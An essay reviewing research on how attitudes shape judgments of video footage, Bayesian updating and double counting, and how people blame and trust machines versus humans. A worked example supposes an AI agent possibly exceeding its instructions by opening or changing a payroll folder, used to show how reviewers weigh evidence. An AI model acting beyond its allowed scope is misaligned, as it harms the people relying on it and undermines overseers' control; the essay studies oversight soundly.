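Watching a video again may not resolve a disagreement about it, because a first judgment can influence what people take from the next look. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *People Show Confirmation Bias Even About Which Way Dots are Moving*, people judged the direction of moving dots in two short films. After deciding about the first film, they gave more attention to evidence in the second that agreed with their decision.

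Kaanders et al. found a similar bias when people chose which visual evidence to look at before reconsidering a decision. People looked more at evidence for their original choice and tended to stick with that choice, even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. Someone rewatching a video of a fight has a similar freedom, since they can choose where on the screen to look, though not what appears there.

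Qu-Lee, Seidel and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between visual confirmation bias, belief consistency, and belief polarization*, tested whether something like this happens with footage of fights. They reanalysed two studies in which people watched the same video twice while a hidden eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one study, 320 people watched an officer and a civilian. In the other, 212 people watched a Black actor and a White actor. Participants made decisions about punishment after each viewing.

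The researchers compared the path of each person's gaze in the first viewing with its path in the second, and called the degree of repetition "visual confirmation bias". A viewer who watched the officer for the first half of the clip and the civilian for the second half in both viewings would score high, while one who watched the officer throughout the first viewing and the civilian throughout the second viewing would score lower.

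Before running the main analysis, Qu-Lee and colleagues registered their plan, including how they would measure repetition in people's gaze patterns and which links they would test. Registering the plan matters because a single eye-tracking recording can produce many measures, and researchers who try them all are likely to find a relationship by chance. The team expected repetition to be related to how consistent people's punishments were across the two viewings, and to polarization in those punishments, but it was not reliably linked to either. They then looked for circumstances in which a link might appear, but these analyses were exploratory and can only suggest ideas for another study.

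The samples were large enough that the studies would probably have detected a strong link. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a different, small effect, which would explain about 3.5 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. If all the recordings were usable, the study of 320 people would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of detecting a simple link of that size, and the study of 212 people nearly an eight in ten chance. Both studies could easily have missed a weaker link.

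The result does not overturn the 2014 finding, because the two papers asked different questions. Granot and colleagues asked whether identification matters more among people who look at the officer often. Qu-Lee and colleagues asked whether repeating one's own pattern of looking matters. A viewer who stares at the officer both times and a viewer who ignores him both times are each repeating a pattern, but the 2014 result suggests that attitudes would affect only the first viewer's verdict.

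It also doesn't show whether watching twice is better than watching once. Everyone in both studies saw the video again, so no comparison group answered the questions a second time without rewatching it. People may change an answer because they have had longer to think, or keep it because they want to appear consistent.

Some evidence suggests that another look can help when the task has a correct answer. Two conference abstracts describe experiments in which people judged from scatterplots how closely two things were related, and their estimates tended to fit their beliefs. *Early Stage Eye-fixations Reveal Belief-Driven Bias in Correlation Perception* found that beliefs were linked to gaze mainly in the first seconds. *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation* reports that repeated looks reduced the bias. But a scatterplot stays still, and its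 correlation can be calculated. Replaying a video of an ambiguous shove gives a viewer another chance to see how the arm moved, but no new information about what the officer intended.

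## Seeing, judging or reasonable inference

Most of the evidence comes from viewers' answers to questions about footage, and an attitude can change those answers without changing what viewers see. It may affect only their judgment or memory, or lead them to answer out of loyalty to their side. They may also combine the footage with what they already know, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

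### Whether attitudes reach vision

In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl make the most thorough case against the idea that attitudes change vision. The paper was published with replies from other researchers. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires or emotions change what people see, and argued that none provides compelling evidence because a few flaws recur throughout them.

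One flaw in such experiments is that participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. In a well-known experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper than people without one. Other researchers repeated it but told participants, falsely, that the backpack held monitoring equipment, and the effect disappeared. When asked, many participants had guessed the experiment's purpose, and only those people had given steeper estimates.

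Researchers may also mistake a judgment for a perception. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. A later team asked some participants how far away the target looked, and others how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account. Only the second group showed the effect. Similarly, conservatives rated darkened photographs of Barack Obama as more "representative" of him than lightened ones, while liberals did the opposite. Firestone and Scholl doubted that either group saw his skin differently. They suspected that conservatives would also rate a picture of Obama with red horns as more representative than one with a halo.

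They also looked for effects that should have cancelled out. People judge grey patches to be darker after reading negative words, and people also pick a darker patch from a scale to match a negative word printed in grey. But if negative words really make grey look darker, the patches on the scale should look darker too, and people should choose the correct one.

Much of the research on footage is open to the same objections. Whether an officer acted fairly is a matter of judgment, and whether a protester "blocked" someone largely is too. The men who put on red or blue jackets and then judged their own team's reach to be faster could guess what the researchers expected as easily as the people with backpacks could. Their brain scans don't show whether they saw the reaches differently or only judged them differently, because parts of the visual cortex are also active when people imagine or remember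 things.

Firestone and Scholl accept that people see different things when they look at or attend to different places. They compare this to closing one's eyes, which changes what reaches the visual system but not how it works. So they would accept that a Dartmouth supporter who follows the ball and misses the tackle saw a different game, in the ordinary sense of "saw." But such differences in looking and attention can't easily explain why people disagreed about the officer even when they had looked at him equally often.

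The distinction between seeing and judging also affects whether a juror's mistake can be corrected. Visual illusions persist even when people know they are illusions. If loyalty worked like an illusion, telling a juror about its effect would not change what the juror saw. But a juror who has misjudged whether something was a shove may change their mind after hearing a good argument or a clearer definition of "shove".

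### Replies from other researchers

Emily Balcetis, who worked on the eye-tracking studies of fights, and Shana Cole replied in a commentary published with Firestone and Scholl's paper. They pointed out that a false story about a backpack creates its own expectation by suggesting that the backpack shouldn't matter. They also described experiments in which participants would struggle to guess the "right" answer. In one, people had to stand a set distance from either chocolates or dog faeces. If chocolates look closer than they are, people should stand further away from them to compensate, but participants trying to help the researchers would be unlikely to think of that.

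This addresses guessing well, but judgment less well. Firestone and Scholl noted that similar effects occur when people estimate the distance to places they can't see, such as Coney Island, so vision can't be responsible for those estimates.

Diane Beck and John Clevenger objected to the comparison with closing one's eyes. When people search video clips for humans or vehicles, activity throughout the visual cortex shifts towards whatever they are looking for. A viewer watching for violence might therefore process a scene differently from one who isn't, even if both look at the same spot. But researchers in such experiments tell people what to search for, so the results don't show that loyalty has the same effect.

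The philosopher Ned Block thought the answer depends partly on what counts as perception. In an experiment he described, people memorised a pattern of 12 dots and mentally laid it over a second pattern to find the one empty space. With enough time, they remembered more than 90 per cent of the first pattern. Imagination can evidently combine with sight, but forming the image took at least a second, which a viewer rarely has during a scuffle.

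### A measure that viewers can't easily adjust

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tried to measure perception without relying on what people said. When people follow a moving dot, the speed of their eyes reflects how fast they perceive it to be moving. Twenty students watched two dots cross a screen, one after the other, and said which was faster. In the second half of the experiment, they earned ten cents for correctly naming one dot and one cent for correctly naming the other. Half the students earned more for the first dot, and half for the second. The money biased their answers towards the dot that earned them more, but did not make their eyes follow it any faster.

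Wolf and colleagues concluded that the students' perception had not changed. But the better-paid answer could be worth choosing even when a student thought it was probably wrong. A student who thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that the ten-cent dot was faster would still earn two cents on average by choosing it, compared with 0.8 cents for choosing the other. The experiment is good evidence that answers can shift while vision stays the same, but weaker evidence about a football fan who wants his team to be innocent and isn't paid to say so.

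In their other experiments, people searched for digits hidden in visual noise or viewed ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Motivation or the choice of interpretation was linked to differences in perception only when people could choose where to look. This fits the view that attitudes affect what people see mainly by influencing where they look.

Expectations seem to work in a similar way. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* compared the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, with offering rewards and with showing long or short lines more often. All three biased people's decisions about length, but only the illusion changed how long the lines looked.

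Some researchers instead try to separate seeing from answering with mathematical models of people's choices and reaction times. In these models, a response bias gives one answer a head start, while a perceptual bias makes evidence for it build up faster. Wolf and colleagues warn that a response bias that grows during the decision can also look like evidence building up faster. Measuring how well people tell two things apart separately from how readily they report one of them doesn't isolate seeing either, because a change in what they see or a habit of answering could make them readier to report it.

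The police and protest studies used no measure comparable to how fast the eyes follow a dot. Until researchers try such a measure with realistic footage, differences in judgment better explain most of the disagreement, though differences in where viewers look sometimes add to it.

### Answering for one's side

At the Supreme Court hearing on the chase tape, Justice Breyer described Harris weaving between oncoming cars and going through a red light. Harris's lawyer, Craig Jones, replied, "Well, I didn't see that," according to the transcript quoted by Kahan and colleagues. Jones may not have seen it, but he was also there to represent Harris. People who answer surveys may similarly give answers that support their political party instead of reporting what they believe, which political scientists call expressive responding.

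Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, tested this with a question that should have been easy. On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Schaffner and Luks showed people a photograph of the crowd at Trump's inauguration and one of the much larger crowd at Obama's in 2009, and asked which photograph had more people in it, without saying which inauguration each one showed.

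According to the researchers' account in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, one in seven Trump supporters chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of non-voters. IFLScience's *Trump supporters and the emperor's new crowd size* gives the exact figure for Trump voters as 15 per cent. If 2 or 3 per cent of any group would make a careless mistake, about 12 or 13 per cent of Trump voters gave the wrong answer for some other reason.

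Schaffner and Luks argued that people chose the wrong photograph out of loyalty, since the correct answer was in front of everyone. Some people may instead have recognised the photographs and answered the question of which event drew more people. That would still be a political answer, but not necessarily a deliberate falsehood. Among Trump voters, 85 per cent chose correctly.

Ross and Levy repeated the study in 2023 and found a smaller version of the same effect, according to *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports that Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to choose the wrong photograph.

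An effect of this size could explain some of the results with protest footage. Trump supporters were only seven to nine percentage points more likely than others to falsely report fights, fires and broken windows at the Women's March. The whole difference could arise if about one in eight Trump supporters answered out of loyalty. The shifts of 21 to 35 points in the protest experiment would require many more people to do so. But people may find it easier to give a loyal answer about an ambiguous scene, where it doesn't feel like lying.

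Other results are harder to explain as expressive responding. The false report about a knife misled even people who did not identify with the police. In Sommers's survey, people who identified with the police were more willing than others to say that officers had used force against the aggressive man. But the Stanford students' complaints about the news from Beirut fit expressive responding well, because accusing a broadcaster of bias is a natural way to support one's side, even if the broadcast seemed fair.

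In *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, Sommers set out to explain disagreement among well-intentioned people, but she could not tell from her questionnaires whether everyone answered in good faith. More broadly, *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) says researchers still debate whether Americans who say they believe political falsehoods are sincere.

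### Paying people to be accurate

Paying for correct answers can discourage people from answering out of loyalty. If Schaffner and Luks had offered a dollar for choosing the right photograph, and the share of Trump voters who chose wrongly had fallen from 15 to 3 per cent, almost all of the excess wrong answers would have been expressions of loyalty. If the share had fallen only to 9 per cent, about half would have been.

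Balcetis and Cole describe an experiment that used rewards in a simpler task. Researchers showed a letter to one eye and a number to the other, so that the two competed for the viewer's attention. One kind of image earned points towards raffle tickets, and the other lost points. People also gained points for reporting everything they saw and lost points for leaving something out. They still mostly reported only the kind of image that earned points. But the researchers didn't tell them how large the reward for accuracy was, so some may have thought an incomplete answer would earn more points.

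The size and form of the payment matter. In the experiment with hidden digits, Wolf and colleagues paid one euro for every 500 points and deducted five points for a wrong answer. A mistake therefore cost one cent, which may not be much to someone who cares about their side. In the experiment with moving dots, paying more for one correct answer than for the other created a bias, so a fair test has to pay equally for each correct answer.

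Even then, payment may do more than make people honest. It may also lead them to watch more carefully, or to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers could prevent the extra care by announcing the payment only after the video ends. They also need an answer key to decide which answers to pay for. A key is easy to write for whether a man had a knife but hard to write for whether an officer was fair, which is the kind of question viewers disagree on most.

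Kahan's 2016 paper *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* lists whether money can remove political bias as one of several unsettled issues. The experiments with dots and letters don't show whether it can when people watch footage of a protest or an arrest.

### When background knowledge should change the answer

Two viewers with different expectations can reach different conclusions about a protest without either making a mistake, and so can two reviewers of an AI agent's work. Suppose the agent was told to reconcile some invoices and change nothing outside one folder, and the reviewers have to decide whether it exceeded those instructions. One has checked hundreds of the agent's jobs and puts the chance that it did at 2 per cent. The other knows that a recent update has caused trouble in similar jobs and puts it at 60 per cent.

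The replay shows the agent opening a payroll folder for two seconds before the recording cuts to another screen. The agent may have changed something there, or it may only have been looking for a missing invoice. Suppose a moment like this appears in 40 per cent of jobs where the agent exceeds its instructions and 10 per cent of jobs where it doesn't. The clip is then four times as likely if the agent exceeded its instructions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

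Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine this evidence with what each reviewer already believed:

odds after the clip = odds before the clip × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The first reviewer starts with odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.02. Multiplying by 4 gives about 0.08, a chance of about 7.5 per cent. The second starts with odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and ends with odds of 6, a chance of about 86 per cent.

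A clearer clip might show the agent saving a change to a payroll file. This would be almost conclusive, although somebody might have added that file to the job. If the clip's likelihood ratio is 200, it should persuade both reviewers. The table shows how each clip, seen on its own, would change their original estimates.

| Reviewer | Before watching | After the ambiguous clip | After the clear clip |
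|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the agent | 2% | 7.5% | 80% |
| Distrusts the agent | 60% | 86% | 99.7% |

The ambiguous clip increases the gap between the reviewers from 58 to about 78 percentage points, although both have followed the rule correctly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* notes that a particular piece of evidence can increase disagreement, so polarization alone does not show that anyone is biased. The same paper proves that each person should expect more information to bring the other's opinion closer to their own, on average. Both reviewers can therefore reasonably expect the replay to persuade the other, although one of them will be wrong.

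Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the original estimates are sound. The first reviewer has a good reason for his 2 per cent if it comes from hundreds of checked jobs. But if it comes from liking the company that made the agent, he can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach a poor conclusion.

Whether the reviewers should agree also depends on what they are asked. They should give different answers about how likely it is that the agent exceeded its instructions, but they should agree on how strongly the clip points that way and on whether it shows a file being changed. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* explains that jurors face a stricter rule, because they must decide on the evidence about particular officers, not on their views of the police in general. Jurors may therefore have to set aside an expectation that would be sensible in everyday life.

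### Counting the same opinion twice

Sensible use of background knowledge can easily turn into an error. Suppose the trusting reviewer reasonably guesses that the agent was probably looking for an invoice, since it rarely exceeds its instructions. But he then writes "looked for an invoice" in his notes. When he comes to judge the agent, he reasons that it rarely exceeds its instructions and that the replay showed it doing nothing wrong. He has used his original opinion twice, first to interpret the clip and then to reach his verdict.

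In the simplest version of this mistake, he multiplies by his original odds twice. Those odds are about 0.0204 before rounding, so he gets 0.0204 × 0.0204 × 4, or about 0.0017. He now thinks there is only a 0.2 per cent chance that the agent went too far. The clip has cut his suspicion to less than a tenth of what it was, when it should have nearly quadrupled it.

The distrustful reviewer can make the same mistake. She would then calculate 1.5 × 1.5 × 4, which gives odds of 9, or a 90 per cent chance. This is close to the correct answer of 86 per cent, so probably nobody would notice. The error is much larger for the trusting reviewer because his original opinion was much further from even odds.

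In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) model people who first interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they currently believe, and then treat the interpretation as if it were the evidence. They call this "double updating". In this model, it produces confirmation bias and can drive people's beliefs apart even when they see the same information. Fryer and colleagues report results consistent with the model from an online experiment in which people interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty.

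The error gets worse as a reviewer watches more ambiguous evidence. If the trusting reviewer correctly combined three independent clips like the one of the payroll folder, he would put the chance that the agent had exceeded its instructions at 57 per cent. If he instead counted his latest opinion twice with each clip, he would be almost certain after the second clip that the agent had stayed within them.

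Double counting would also make him more trusting whatever the replay showed. The absence of the payroll scene is mild evidence that the agent behaved, and should reduce his estimate of the chance that it misbehaved from 2 to about 1.3 per cent. With double counting, his estimate falls below 0.2 per cent whether or not the scene appears. Under Bayes' rule, he can't expect the replay to make him more trusting, because the possible changes in each direction must balance out on average.

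The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that ambiguous evidence can sometimes make such predictable shifts rational. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is reasonable to be unsure what one should conclude from it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an online essay, disputes his argument. Even if Dorst is right, the reviewer who counted his opinion twice still made an error.

### Whether people want the answer or expect it

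Even a clear departure from neutral reading doesn't show that people wanted a particular answer. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that two common kinds of experiment often can't establish such a motive. In one, which they call "Outcome Switching", researchers describe the same methods but change whether the conclusion is one people like or dislike politically. In the other, researchers change which political party the information seems to come from. Either change can affect what people expect to be true as well as what they want to be true.

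*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants read about Robert Linden, a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate from Harvard. Some read that he considered climate change a high risk, and others that he considered it a low one. His qualifications stayed the same, but participants were more likely to call him an expert if his view was common in their cultural group.

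This looks like motivated reasoning, but differing expectations could produce it too, even in people who don't care about politics. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that the risk is high, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Linden is an expert. She believes experts are right 90 per cent of the time and other people only half the time. If Linden says the risk is low, she should lower her estimate of the chance that he is an expert to about 26 per cent. A man who shares her beliefs about Linden and experts, but is 90 per cent sure that the risk is low, should raise his to about 62 per cent.

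By the same calculation, the woman should also give Linden some weight and now be only 79 per cent sure that the risk is high. If she dismisses him and stays as sure as she was before, Bayes' rule can't explain her response. An experiment that recorded only whether she considers him an expert would not show whether her confidence had changed.

Kahan agrees that expectation and motivation are easy to confuse, but thinks group loyalties often cause both. A loyal member of a group adopts its beliefs, then gives more weight to evidence that supports them. Her loyalty influences both steps, even though it looks as if her existing beliefs determine how she weighs the evidence. The Cultural Cognition Project adds that anyone who judges evidence by how well it fits their beliefs can remain stuck with a mistaken belief.

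Kahan proposes separating the two by changing what the evidence means for people's loyalties. For instance, researchers could change whether people think that accepting evidence of climate change fits their group's support for free markets. If people then weigh the same evidence differently, while what they expect to be true stays the same, ordinary confirmation bias can't explain the change.

The labels in the protest experiment may have led jurors to expect different behavior from the protesters. A better test would describe the protesters the same way to everyone but vary who benefits from the verdict. Some jurors could learn that a ruling against the protesters would protect a clinic they support, and others that it would restrict their own side's demonstrations. Both groups should then expect similar behavior from the crowd, so a difference in what they report would be stronger evidence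 of motivation.

Kahan also argues that politically motivated reasoning can be "perfectly rational" for an ordinary citizen. One person's opinion about climate change hardly affects the climate, but it may affect what their friends think of them. This sense of "rational" is different from following Bayes' rule, and it applies less well to a juror or a reviewer, whose verdict directly affects somebody else.

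### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they predict different results when researchers change one part of an experiment.

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Attitudes change vision itself | People looking at the same place show differences in a measure they can't easily adjust, such as the speed at which their eyes follow a moving arm |
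| Attitudes direct people's eyes | The gap shrinks when everyone has to look at the same part of the screen |
| People judge the scene differently | They agree on where and when an arm moved, but not on whether the movement was a shove |
| People remember the scene differently | They agree while the video is playing and disagree later |
| People answer out of loyalty | The gap shrinks when researchers offer equal pay for every correct answer after the video ends |
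| People start with different expectations | Both groups give the clip the same weight and change their opinions in the same direction |
| People count their expectations twice | The same ambiguous clip makes each group more certain of its original view |
| People want a particular answer | Viewers with the same expectations report different things when different verdicts would benefit their side |

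To test the two explanations that involve expectations, researchers need to ask viewers for probabilities before and after the clip. In the payroll folder example, the ratio of each reviewer's final odds to their original odds would be 4 if both had followed Bayes' rule. If they had counted their prior opinions twice, the ratio would be about 0.08 for the trusting reviewer and 6 for the distrustful one.

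Real answers would be much less exact. Someone who says 2 per cent when he means 1 per cent roughly doubles the odds he reports, which is enough to hide a good deal of bias or create the appearance of it. Researchers would therefore need many viewers and many clips, including some that experts agree are clear. If a reviewer watches the agent save a forbidden change and still thinks it is almost certainly innocent, ambiguous footage can't explain that judgment.

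## Judging the same behaviour when a machine did it

In the protest experiment, viewers reported different behaviour from the same crowd depending on what they heard about its cause. In similar experiments with machines, everyone learns about the same action, but some people hear that a human did it and others that a machine did. Most of these experiments concern car accidents, and they usually use written stories instead of video.

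In *Using Simulation-software-generated Animations to Investigate Attitudes Towards Autonomous Vehicles Accidents*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers present accidents involving self-driving cars. Twelve of the fourteen entries in their table used written stories, sometimes with pictures. Footage of real accidents is scarce and may distress viewers, and researchers can't easily change one detail while keeping the rest the same. The team therefore proposed making short animations with driving simulation software.

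A written story gives all its readers the same facts. When people read that a car swerved and hit a parked vehicle, none of them can claim to have seen it brake. These experiments can therefore show that people judge humans and machines differently for the same act, but not that they see the act differently.

### The same accident with a different driver

The same team ran two such experiments with illustrated stories. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) gave 206 people in Britain six stories about dangerous moments on the road. Half read that an advanced computer system was driving, and half that an experienced human was. Both drivers had "an impeccable safety record". In one story, the vehicle swerves to avoid a child who runs out from between two parked cars. Participants read each story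 with three endings (a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries) and rated how much they blamed the driver.

In five of the six stories, people blamed the computer more than the human. The effect was small, since the label explained about 4 per cent of the variation in blame between participants. But when a story ended in a near miss, people blamed the computer and the human about equally.

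In the sixth story, by contrast, people blamed the human driver more. A car goes round a stopped bus, and a pedestrian steps out from in front of the bus. Zhang and colleagues suspected that readers expect a human to realise that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road, but expect a computer to react quickly when something happens without warning.

To test this, the researchers gave 200 other people stories with stronger or weaker warning signs. In one pair, two pedestrians at the kerb either quarrel fiercely or chat pleasantly before one steps into the road. People tended to blame the human more than the computer when the warning was strong, and the computer more when the warning was weak. This reversal was small and the evidence for it is not especially strong (p = 0.032), but it is consistent with the bus story.

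It also fits the idea that people judge drivers by what they should have been able to do. If computers do react faster than humans, a computer that reacts too late has fallen further short of what it should have been able to do, and blaming it more could be a sensible use of background knowledge. But that depends on the belief being accurate, and many people may be wrong about what self-driving cars can do. Harder situations can also reduce blame about equally for human and machine drivers, as they did in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, an earlier set of experiments.

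Zhang and colleagues also asked participants in the computer group, before they read the stories, how much they trusted self-driving cars and how likely they were to use one. Neither answer predicted how much they blamed the car, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.13. But people who trusted the technology beforehand trusted the car much more after the incidents, with correlations of about 0.6.

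The study could have missed a real link between prior attitudes and blame. The computer group had 103 people, so the researchers would have missed a correlation of 0.2 about half the time. Attitudes to the police predicted judgments of an officer's conduct about that strongly in Sommers's survey. The researchers also thought their stories might have left too little doubt about who was at fault. The correlation for trust may be inflated, because people answered similar questions before and after the stories and may have repeated their earlier answers.

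### When the machine breaks a rule

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) used nine stories in which a car deliberately crosses the centre line to get round something. In the first experiment (129 people), the line was broken and crossing it was legal. In the second (152 people), the car illegally crossed solid double lines.

People blamed the computer more than the human for the illegal manoeuvre and trusted it less afterwards. When the manoeuvre was legal, they blamed the computer more only in emergencies, such as when a deer walked into the road. In slower situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, they did not clearly blame one more than the other. The researchers suggest that swerving in an emergency is easy to justify, so people judge how well the driver did it, and they expect a computer to do it very well.

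How the manoeuvre ended affected blame more than whether a human or a computer was driving. In the legal version, people gave about 1.8 points more blame on a scale from 0 to 10 when it ended in a collision instead of a near miss. Judging from the published statistics, they gave the computer about 0.6 points more than the human, averaged over all the stories, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. One reader's rating of a crash would be a poor guide to whether that reader had been told the driver was a human or a computer.

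Other studies mostly agree that people judge machines more harshly. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, people judged life-and-death choices on the road more morally permissible when a human made them. The researchers thought people might find it easier to imagine themselves in the human's position, with a split second to decide. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises research in which people demanded much more safety from automated drivers than from human ones. Most people think they drive better than average, so they may believe a car drives worse than they do even when it is safer than the average driver.

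### When a human shares the controls

Machines can also receive less blame than humans. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes stories in which one driver controls the car and another monitors and can intervene. The researchers randomly assigned 786 people to read about one of the four possible pairings of humans and machines. When both drivers made a mistake and a pedestrian died, people blamed the human more than the machine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, this held whether the human was driving or monitoring. The institute says the full research included almost 5,000 people, and suggests that the public doesn't yet see such a car as an agent that acts freely.

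Portraying a robot as autonomous also seems to affect how much people blame it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when the researchers portrayed it as autonomous. When they portrayed it as non-autonomous, people blamed it about as much as they blamed the surroundings.

Labelling the driver a machine has no fixed effect on blame. People may judge a machine harshly when it is the only driver and leniently when a human could have stopped it. The label may also change what people mean by "blame". Someone who blames an autonomous system may be thinking of the company that built it, so two readers could agree about every detail of the driving and still give different blame ratings.

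### Watching a robot or an automated drive

With video, people can also disagree about what the machine did. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), viewers watched clips of a robot succeeding or failing in different ways. Overall, 94 per cent agreed with the researchers about whether it had succeeded. But in one clip, the robot put a reusable thermos in the rubbish and left a disposable plastic bottle on the table, and 42 per cent of viewers thought it had succeeded.

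Those viewers may not have missed anything. The robot moved the thermos without trouble. Its mistake was choosing the wrong object, and viewers could recognise that only if they knew what it was supposed to throw away. A viewer who doesn't know has to guess the goal from the action, and one who assumes the robot is competent will probably guess a goal that makes the action correct. The researchers did not test this explanation, since they never varied what viewers thought of the robot or told anyone that a human was controlling it.

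People also use a robot's performance to judge whether a human is controlling it. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), 20 people worked with a robot without knowing whether it was autonomous or remotely operated. Afterwards, 13 guessed that it was autonomous, three guessed that someone was operating it, and four were unsure. Those who thought it was autonomous mentioned clumsy handovers that a human would have avoided, while those who suspected an operator mentioned how well it had collaborated. If people expect machines to make mistakes of this kind, a machine label might lead them to call a doubtful handover a mistake, but this experiment only examined how they guessed who was in control from the robot's performance.

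*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a study in which 32 people experienced a calm and a more dynamic style of automated driving, and then experienced both again. Before the repeats, the researchers falsely told them that the car might now hit a pedestrian. The drives were identical to the earlier ones, but one participant complained that the warning had given away that the dynamic drive would be more aggressive, and was surprised to learn that it was the same drive as before. A single remark can't show how common this experience is, and a drive may feel different the second time for other reasons. A larger experiment could test whether such a warning changes how fast or rough a drive seems.

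### Human and AI labels on the same arguments

The clearest recent evidence about labels comes from text. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to judge comments on news stories. Each participant read 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion drawn from one or two cases. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, which differed only in who had supposedly written the comments. In reality, people had written all of them with help from AI.

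Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5, and at the end rated their trust in the commenter on a similar scale. The table shows the average ratings.

| Label | Logic of the flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

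People rated the same bad arguments almost a full point higher when they thought a human had written them than when they saw no label. The AI label made little difference compared with no label. So people were more lenient towards humans but showed no sign of being harsher towards AI. Perhaps readers already suspect that an unlabelled comment comes from AI, but we can't tell from the experiment what they assumed.

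The human label made people worse at telling faulty comments from sound ones, a skill that researchers call sensitivity. The gap between average ratings of the two shrank from about 1.4 points without a label to about 0.5 with the human one. If people had simply become more generous, ratings of the sound comments should have risen too, but they averaged about 3.8 in all conditions, which left room to rise on a five-point scale. People who saw the human label felt about as confident as those who saw the other labels.

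This is harder to defend as a sensible use of background knowledge than the extra blame for a slow computer. Whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given doesn't depend on who wrote it. A reader might charitably assume that a human commenter had more evidence than he mentioned, and even experts often disagree about which comments in this collection contain fallacies. But the participants had received an introduction to fallacies, and their task was to judge the logic.

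Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, but each person saw only one label, which made the comparison between human and AI authors less obvious. The result also held among the 415 people who could correctly say afterwards which label they had seen. A bigger limitation is that the participants judged written comments, which stay on the screen and contain everything the reader needs. Someone watching a robot or an AI agent has to notice events as they happen and work out their purpose.

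Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels made little difference to the models' ratings, but the models separated good from bad arguments by only 0.7 to 1.2 points on average, less than the people who saw no label.

### Trust and how closely people check

The labels also affected how long people took to evaluate the comments. Those who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else, a difference of 11 per cent, or about six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people relied on the label instead of thinking the argument through. The result fits that interpretation, but the experiment didn't control how long people spent, so they may have finished sooner because they found the comments convincing, not the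 other way round.

Something similar can happen when people supervise a machine, and the danger is greater because people may not be watching when it makes an error. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving cars, describes older experiments on when people step in. Lee and Moray studied how operators' trust in automation affects when they take back control, and Muir and Moray studied how a machine's incompetence reduces that trust. Körber and colleagues studied the effects of promoting trust in an automated car and concluded that too much trust can make drivers worse at taking over.

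Checking a machine's work less often can lead a person to check it even less. Suppose a machine makes an error in one job out of ten. Over a hundred jobs, a person who checks every job will find about ten errors, while a person who checks one job in ten will find about one. If the second person remembers the single error but forgets how few jobs he checked, he will think the machine makes errors a tenth as often as it does, and may check even less. The two people might then watch the same replay with very different expectations, each based on their own experience of the machine.

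Researchers can also create an expectation with a description. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), participants read the same account of a car's AI helping with planning, parking and steering, with the AI called either "trustworthy" or "reliable". They then rated whether it deserved blame and how confident they were in its driving. Both words are compliments, so comparing them would reveal little about how people respond when told a system is bad. The participants also never saw the car drive.

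*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) first showed viewers either ten videos in which an automated car handled everything safely or ten in which it failed. Viewers then watched further drives and decided whether they would take over. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) kept the driving scenarios the same but varied the accuracy of the accompanying explanations. Viewers rated their confidence in the car after each video.

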